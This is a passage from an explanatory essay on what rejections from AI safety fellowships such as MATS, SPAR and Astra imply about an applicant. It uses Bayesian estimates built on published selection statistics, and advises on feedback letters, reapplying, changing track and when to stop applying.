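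| A website where people apply to many programmes and get recommendations | LinkedIn may be good enough, and too few programmes might join |
| A convention for the best rejected applicants | Neither the programmes nor the applicants might come |

In a September 2026 follow-up, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, CalEA published two letters for the Lisbon AI Safety Hub. Anyone may copy them. One is for near misses, people the programme would have taken if it had more places. The other is for long shots, who need to learn much more first.

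The rejection templates show how easily a kind letter can mislead. In the long-shot version, the hub says it had more strong applicants than places and turned away people it would gladly have worked with. That is probably true of the near misses, but a long-shot applicant will naturally think it means her. The near-miss version usefully tells applicants they were among the strongest. It then lists what the hub looks for and says the applicant stood out on some of it, without specifying which parts. A reviewer could fix this in under a minute by deleting the items that don't apply.

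*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, written by a fellow, makes a more demanding proposal. Programmes already tell rejected applicants that their profile was impressive, which sounds hollow when everybody hears it. The fellow argues that a programme that means it should write the applicant a letter of recommendation that gives their strengths, their main weaknesses, the reason for the rejection and a contact for questions. Other programmes could use the letter to fast-track the applicant. The fellow adds that staff who wouldn't be comfortable signing such a letter shouldn't call the profile impressive.

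A feedback letter that could be forwarded to the next programme would give narrowly rejected applicants a real critique and save that programme some reviewing. The main obstacle is that the first programme does the work while another one benefits. The fellow thinks only the large programmes, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, could make these letters normal. One reviewer's mistake could also hurt an applicant's later applications, particularly if programmes began to expect a letter and treated its absence as a bad sign. Letting applicants decide whether to forward the letter would help them avoid passing on a mistaken review, but it wouldn't stop programmes from holding a missing letter against them.

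### Learning from an application without a reply

The engineer can use the application questions to test her own work before she submits anything. If a form asks her to explain in 300 words why her research would reduce the risks from AI, she may find that she can explain the drop from 78% to 70% in detail but can't name anyone who would act differently because of it. A rejection letter probably wouldn't have mentioned that gap. When applicants describe an experiment, SPAR wants them to explain its rationale, the data they expect, how they would interpret the data, and how the experiment would advance AI safety. She could write that explanation for her next four model sizes whether or not she applies.

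Tests can expose more specific gaps. The person who applied to seven programmes had to guess many of the multiple-choice answers in LASR's assessment, which covered standard machine-learning topics such as support vector machines. The applicant still scored a quite good 544 out of 600, and so learned more from the guessing than from the score. The engineer should write down every topic she guessed on as soon as the test ends.

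She should also keep her answers to work tests. Astra's empirical track gives applicants five hours to turn a research topic into hypotheses, experiments and a 30-minute presentation. A week after such a test, she could redo the task with no time limit. If the second version is much better, she mainly needs practice working quickly, but if it has the same gaps, she probably needs to learn something or ask somebody. Her reading group could comment on both versions, but she should check the rules before sharing the task itself, since the programme may use it again.

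A rejected research proposal is worth keeping too. It contains a question, a method and a reason to care about the answer, which is most of what Hobbhahn wants people to show a senior researcher before they start. The engineer could cut it to a page and link to it from a cold email.

The deadline itself also has some value for someone whose solo project might otherwise drift. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, so deadlines now come every few months, and an applicant who misses one no longer has to wait half a year for the next. One person who has reviewed applications for MATS advises giving a prominent place to a single project that is clearly impressive, because a reviewer who sees seven will probably look at only one or two. The engineer could aim to publish her replication a week before the deadline and put the link at the top of her form.

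## How much a rejection says about the applicant

Suppose MATS rejects the engineer's application without giving reasons. She wants to know whether she would do good work in a research fellowship. The rejection alone is fairly weak evidence that she wouldn't. It can become much stronger evidence, or almost none, once she knows how far her application got.

### Working it out from the MATS numbers

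MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts for summer 2026, when 126 of 2,203 applicants received offers. Nobody knows how many of the 2,203 were ready, so the calculation below assumes that:

- 15% of applicants were ready, which is about 330 people
- every offer went to a ready applicant
- 99% of ready applicants passed the AI screen
- 85% of ready applicants reached the streams.

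These are all guesses. With offers for only 126 of the 330 ready people, MATS had to turn away 204 of them. It rejected 2,077 people in total, so someone who knows only that MATS rejected her has about a 10% chance of being ready, down from 15%. If she knows the stage, the answer changes a lot:

| What the applicant knows | People rejected | Ready people among them | Chance that she is ready | Likelihood ratio |
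|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that MATS rejected her | 2,077 | 204 | 10% | 0.62 |
| The AI screen removed her | 212 | 3 | 2% | 0.09 |
| She passed the screen but didn't reach the streams | 1,187 | 46 | 4% | 0.23 |
| She reached the streams but got no offer | 678 | 155 | 23% | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, an applicant rejected by the streams should think it more likely that she is ready than she did before applying. About a third of the applicants who reached the streams were ready, but MATS had too few places for most of them.

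The 23% is an average over 63 people on the waiting list and 615 others. If 90% of the waiting list was ready, the figure for the others would be about 16%, almost the same as their starting figure.

If the engineer has reason to think she is stronger or weaker than the average applicant, she can apply the likelihood ratios to her own estimate. If she started at 25%, she would end at 3% after failing the AI screen, 7% after failing the next stage, or 36% after a rejection from the streams. If she didn't know at which stage she was rejected, she would end at 17%.

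A rejection from a more selective programme is even weaker evidence that the applicant isn't ready. If 15% of Pivotal's applicants were ready and it admitted 3% of applicants, all of them ready, it would reject four in five ready applicants, and a rejected applicant's chance of being ready would fall only from 15% to about 12%.

### What happens if the guesses are wrong

Changing one assumption at a time gives these chances of being ready:

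| Assumption | Any rejection | AI screen | Before the streams | By the streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| 10% of applicants are ready | 5% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% of applicants are ready | 26% | 3% | 8% | 64% |
| 70% of offers go to ready people | 12% | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| 95% of ready people pass the AI screen | 10% | 8% | 3% | 23% |
| 60% of ready people reach the streams | 10% | 2% | 11% | 11% |

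The result for the streams is the least stable. It stays above the starting 15% only if at least 69% of ready applicants reach the streams. It also depends on how MATS counts people. If 1,059 applicants reached the streams, as another MATS table suggests, the result falls from 23% to 17%.

MATS has some evidence about good applicants below the cut, because it let a few through. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* includes 118 people who reached the streams because a language model had recommended them for particular ones, excluding those recommended only for Neel Nanda's. Streams ranked 13 of them, or 11%. These 118 were presumably among the more promising people below the cut, so the rest would have done worse. But if streams would have ranked even 5% of the 1,187 people they never saw, that would add 59 applicants to the 189 they did rank, and the cut would have excluded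 about a quarter of the applicants they would have ranked.

The same table shows that no stream ranked any of the other 892 empirical applicants below the cut. Hardly any stream got to consider them, so this isn't evidence that they were weak.

### How well the rubric score matched the mentors' choices

One way to check the 85% is with the rubric score's AUC, which is how often a ranked applicant outscores an unranked one. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants and 0.68 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.72) for those who reached the streams.

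Suppose the score separates ready people from unready ones equally well, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. About 40% of the people who passed the AI screen went on to the streams. With an AUC of 0.82, a cut at that level would let through about 81% of the ready applicants, and someone rejected at that cut would have an 11% chance of being ready. With an AUC of 0.68, those figures would be about 62% and 20%.

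The higher AUC is partly circular. The lower one probably understates how well the score works across all applicants, because most of the weakest had already been screened out. The true figure is probably in between, so a rejection by the streams should leave the engineer's estimate roughly unchanged. A rejection before the streams should lower it, though perhaps not to 4%.

Low scorers who reached the streams still had a real chance of being ranked. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* splits 575 of the people who reached the streams into tenths by score. Streams ranked 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three tenths and 58 of the 173 in the top three. In the same table, they ranked 19% of the bottom tenth and 30% of the third-lowest, although MATS's commentary describes a strong floor below which streams ranked essentially nobody.

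The streams also disagreed with the score, and presumably with each other. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the score with how each of 25 streams ranked its applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Most streams ranked fewer than a dozen people, so the extremes could be chance, but the typical correlation was only about 0.2. If one interpretability mentor turns the engineer down, she learns little about what the next one would think.

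Adding more tests to the score wouldn't have helped much. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the best addition, half of the research-taste test, raised the AUC by about 0.05, which could be due to chance.

### Predicting who does good research

Mentors' choices are only a stand-in for what the engineer wants to know. A better test is whether the application predicts how well people do once they are in the programme. MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows on research execution, skill in their field, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in these ratings the application could account for in three earlier cohorts:

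| Cohort | Fellows | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people. The model for cohort 7 apparently used five features of the application, and five random features would on average explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, so that cohort's 8% is no better than noise. The other two models apparently used nine features, for which noise would give about 14% and 17%, so their results probably do reflect some real relationship.

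Human reviewers didn't clearly do better. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* finds that four of the reviewers' scores, including one for publication record, explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9.

The coding test was the worst predictor of mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that test scores predicted admission reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the three cohorts, but their correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

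The mentors' ratings are a rough measure. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, and that their ratings barely agreed with separate quality reviews from the same programme (correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06). Even a perfect application process couldn't predict ratings that depend so much on who gives them.

### Why fellows alone are a poor test

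All these comparisons also suffer from range restriction. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who mostly had strong applications. Nobody sees how the other applicants would have done, so the data leave out the largest differences that selection is supposed to detect.

The size of the effect depends on how much narrower the admitted group is. If r is the correlation between application scores and performance among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among admitted people divided by the spread among everyone, then the correlation among admitted people is:

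r among admitted people = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the true correlation among all applicants is 0.5, which would make the score quite useful, and a programme admits the top 5.7% by score. If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.38, and the correlation among those admitted falls to 0.21. The score then explains 25% of the variation among all applicants but under 5% among those admitted. MATS doesn't select purely by score, so the correlation among its fellows should fall less.

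Selection can also hide the value of a skill. Applicants with poor coding scores usually get into MATS only if they excel at something else, such as research, while strong coders can get in with less impressive research. Among fellows, the weaker coders will therefore tend to be the stronger researchers, so coding scores may not correlate with performance, or may even correlate negatively. This could explain the whole pattern that MATS found for its coding test. The test may still deserve less weight, but we can't conclude from these data that it fails to identify people who would have struggled.

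McCurdy and Woodside's student group at Yale interviewed applicants for its fellowship, an introductory programme on effective altruism, and admitted about 15 people each time. After noticing that a few people who barely got in later became extremely involved, they compared interview scores with later involvement for four intakes. The correlations were weak, at −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

A commenter objected that height also has little relationship with pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are still right to pick tall ones. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed during some terms, so those groups were less narrowly selected than professional basketball players. That is a fair answer for those terms, but the groups were very small. The 95% interval for autumn 2019 ran from −0.37 to 0.69, so even a very good interview could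 have produced these results.

The Yale figures are more convincing about people near the cut-off. If interviewers couldn't rank the 15 people they admitted, they probably couldn't tell the fifteenth from the sixteenth either. The group decided to stop ranking for a term, admit everyone above a basic standard, and guarantee later places to people it couldn't fit in. But involvement in a student group is very different from research ability, so these results are weak evidence for the engineer.

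### People who apply again

About a quarter of the applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The gap could arise even if nobody improved after a rejection.

Suppose 15% of rejected applicants were near misses with a 30% chance of being ranked next time, and the rest had a 2% chance. If they all reapplied, streams would rank 6.2% of them. If instead half of the near misses reapplied but only a tenth of the others did, nearly half of the returning applicants would be near misses, and streams would rank about 15% of those who returned. With these invented numbers, the difference in who reapplies is enough to produce the whole gap, even if no one learned anything between applications.

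Some returning applicants probably did improve. They had more time to do research, and they already knew what the form asked. MATS didn't record which round returning applicants had applied to before or how far they got, so it can't separate these explanations.

MATS's commentary suggests that returning applicants mainly did better at the early stages. But among empirical applicants who reached the streams, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups had almost the same average rubric score. Mentors seem to have valued something in returning applicants that the rubric didn't measure. Perhaps these applicants chose more suitable streams or understood the mentors' research better.

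*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* gives a more specific explanation for one applicant's earlier rejections. The applicant had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped. By the time five mentors made offers in 2024, the applicant thought the bigger problem had been a lack of exciting AI safety research to put on the form.

The returning applicants' results at least show that a past rejection doesn't rule people out. But the engineer shouldn't assume that reapplying gives her a 15% chance of being ranked, because someone who narrowly missed last time probably has very different chances from someone who failed the AI screen.

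### Eight rejections may not be eight pieces of evidence

The engineer might apply to several projects in one round and hear no from all of them. SPAR publishes figures that help here. In autumn 2025, applicants had these chances of getting into at least one project:

| Projects applied to | Accepted by at least one | Prediction if each decision were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 13% |
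| 3–5 | 20% | 31% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 52% |

The last column uses the midpoint of each range. If one and a half applications give a 13% chance, each application has a success rate of about 8.9%, and at least one of eight independent applications should succeed 52% of the time. The actual figure was 33%, so an applicant's outcomes are probably correlated. People who apply to many projects may also include some that suit them badly, which would lower their success rate.

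Some of the correlation presumably comes from readiness, because stronger applicants appeal to more mentors. To that extent, each further rejection is new evidence. But her applications also share a CV and the answers to SPAR's general questions. As with copies of one cold email, eight mentors could turn her down for the same reason, such as a vague description of her replication.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ready applicant has a 20% chance of success on each application and an unready one has a 5% chance. An applicant who initially put her chance of being ready at 15% would lower that estimate to 4% after eight rejections if she treated them as independent evidence, or to 13% if she treated them as a single rejection. The right answer is somewhere between the two, but SPAR's figures aren't enough to determine where.

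She should therefore give less weight to rejections that were based on the same information. Eight rejections from projects whose reviewers saw the same answers in the same week may be only as informative as two or three independent ones. MATS and Astra have shared references and coding scores, so their decisions aren't fully independent either. Two rejections a year apart, with new research in between, are much closer to independent, but she had less experience at the time of the first.

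### When a run of rejections should worry her

Individual cases show how much luck and fit can matter. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes getting offers from SPAR, Astra and the very selective ERA, but not from MATS or the unpaid MARS, despite a perfect score on MATS's coding test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone with no machine-learning experience on their CV who got into MATS after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to.

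People who eventually get in are more likely to write such posts, so these cases can't show how often it happens. At least one account comes from someone who never got in. In the discussion *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, a practitioner reports being rejected from every advertised AI safety fellowship for at least five years. In one of those years, politicians cited this person's work in parliament twice. Fellowships select applicants for their own purposes, and someone can do useful work without ever fitting those purposes.

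A whole season of rejections is also quite normal for a good applicant. An applicant with an independent 20% chance at each of five programmes will be rejected by all five about a third of the time.

But rejections that always come early are harder to dismiss. A shortage of places can't explain why someone failed the AI screen, because MATS let 90% of people through it. The shortage explains only part of a rejection at the next stage. Under the original assumptions, two independent rejections at that stage would cut a 15% chance of being ready to about 1%. If the rubric identifies only 60% of ready applicants, two rejections would still cut that chance to about 8%. Discouraged applicants who are told that rejection means nothing may spend years sending applications that never reach a mentor.

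The engineer can learn more from different kinds of evidence than from more letters. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures each applicant scored above the median on, including the coding test, the research-taste test and the rubric score. Streams ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none of the measures and 67% of those who were above it on all five, though only 24 people were in the latter group. The count predicted mentors' choices no better than the rubric score alone, but applicants don't see that score. If her programme turns her down early, a workshop's reviewers find basic errors, and a specialist who has read her code doubts the result, she should worry much more than if three programmes reject her after reading the same form.

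### When to reapply, change track or stop

Whether another application is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as the chance of success. In Pivotal's example, an undergraduate would gain £12,500 from a place and values their time at £20 an hour. A full day spent applying to MATS would cost them £160, so the application is worth it if the chance of an offer is above 1.3%.

Under the original assumptions, a ready applicant has a 38% chance of an offer from MATS, so the undergraduate needs at least a 3.4% chance of being ready. Someone the streams rejected is far above that threshold at 23%, and would still be far above it at 11%. Someone who failed just before the streams is only slightly above it at 4%, and one who failed the AI screen is below it at 2%.

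The 38% is too optimistic for someone who sends in the same form again, however. If the graders missed her research last time, they will probably miss it again. A rejection by the streams is different because new mentors may take part, and the same mentor may have different competition. This suggests a fairly simple rule for reapplying:

- **If a mentor interviewed her, gave her a work test or put her on a waiting list**, she should apply again in the next round and to similar programmes now. She doesn't need to wait until she has a new project.
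- **If she reached the streams but heard nothing from them**, she should apply again, but to different streams and with answers that are more specific to each one.
- **If she never reached a mentor**, she should wait until she can change something that the graders will notice.

A stronger research record would probably improve the engineer's application most. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. She could publish the replication with its controls, or get a reference from someone who has watched her do research. Rewriting her motivation statement would be quicker but would probably help less.

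She might also be applying at the wrong level. CalEA's *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into four stages, from activities anyone can start this week to competitive full-time fellowships. It puts MATS and Astra in the top stage and SPAR one stage below. CalEA filled in its grid of programmes with Claude's help and admits the placements are debatable. One commenter thought it was "wild" to put SPAR in the same box as ERA. Still, someone who fails MATS's early selection rounds twice would do well to try a part-time programme before applying a third time, because a mentor there would see her work every week.

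Changing track is sensible if the engineer has better evidence of her ability in another area. If she does well on engineering tests but specialists keep finding problems with her research questions, she could apply to control streams or for research engineering jobs. Better odds alone aren't a good reason to switch. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track, 5.2% of those who chose theory and 3.8% of those who chose policy, although many chose more than one.

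When to stop applying should depend on how many changed applications have failed. Suppose each early rejection that follows real new work halves the undergraduate's odds of being ready, a compromise between the ratios of 0.23 and 0.69 implied by the more and less accurate versions of the rubric. Her chance of being ready would fall from 15% to about 8% after one rejection, 4% after two and 2% after three. The third takes her below her break-even point of 3.4%, so three is a reasonable limit. Someone who gains less from a place, such as an engineer with a good salary, might stop after two, while someone who can apply in an hour could continue for longer.

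Before giving up, she should get at least one critique from a specialist who has read both the application and the research. If the specialist finds that the application presents good research badly, the three rejections were mostly about the application, and she should fix it and try again. If the specialist finds the same weaknesses in the research, she should stop applying to full-time fellowships for at least a year.

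She can still do research in the evenings during that year. The practitioner with five years of rejections recommends applying outside the effective altruism world too. If she then publishes something clearly better, or a researcher who has worked with her offers to be a referee, she should start counting rejections from zero again, because the earlier ones were for a different application.
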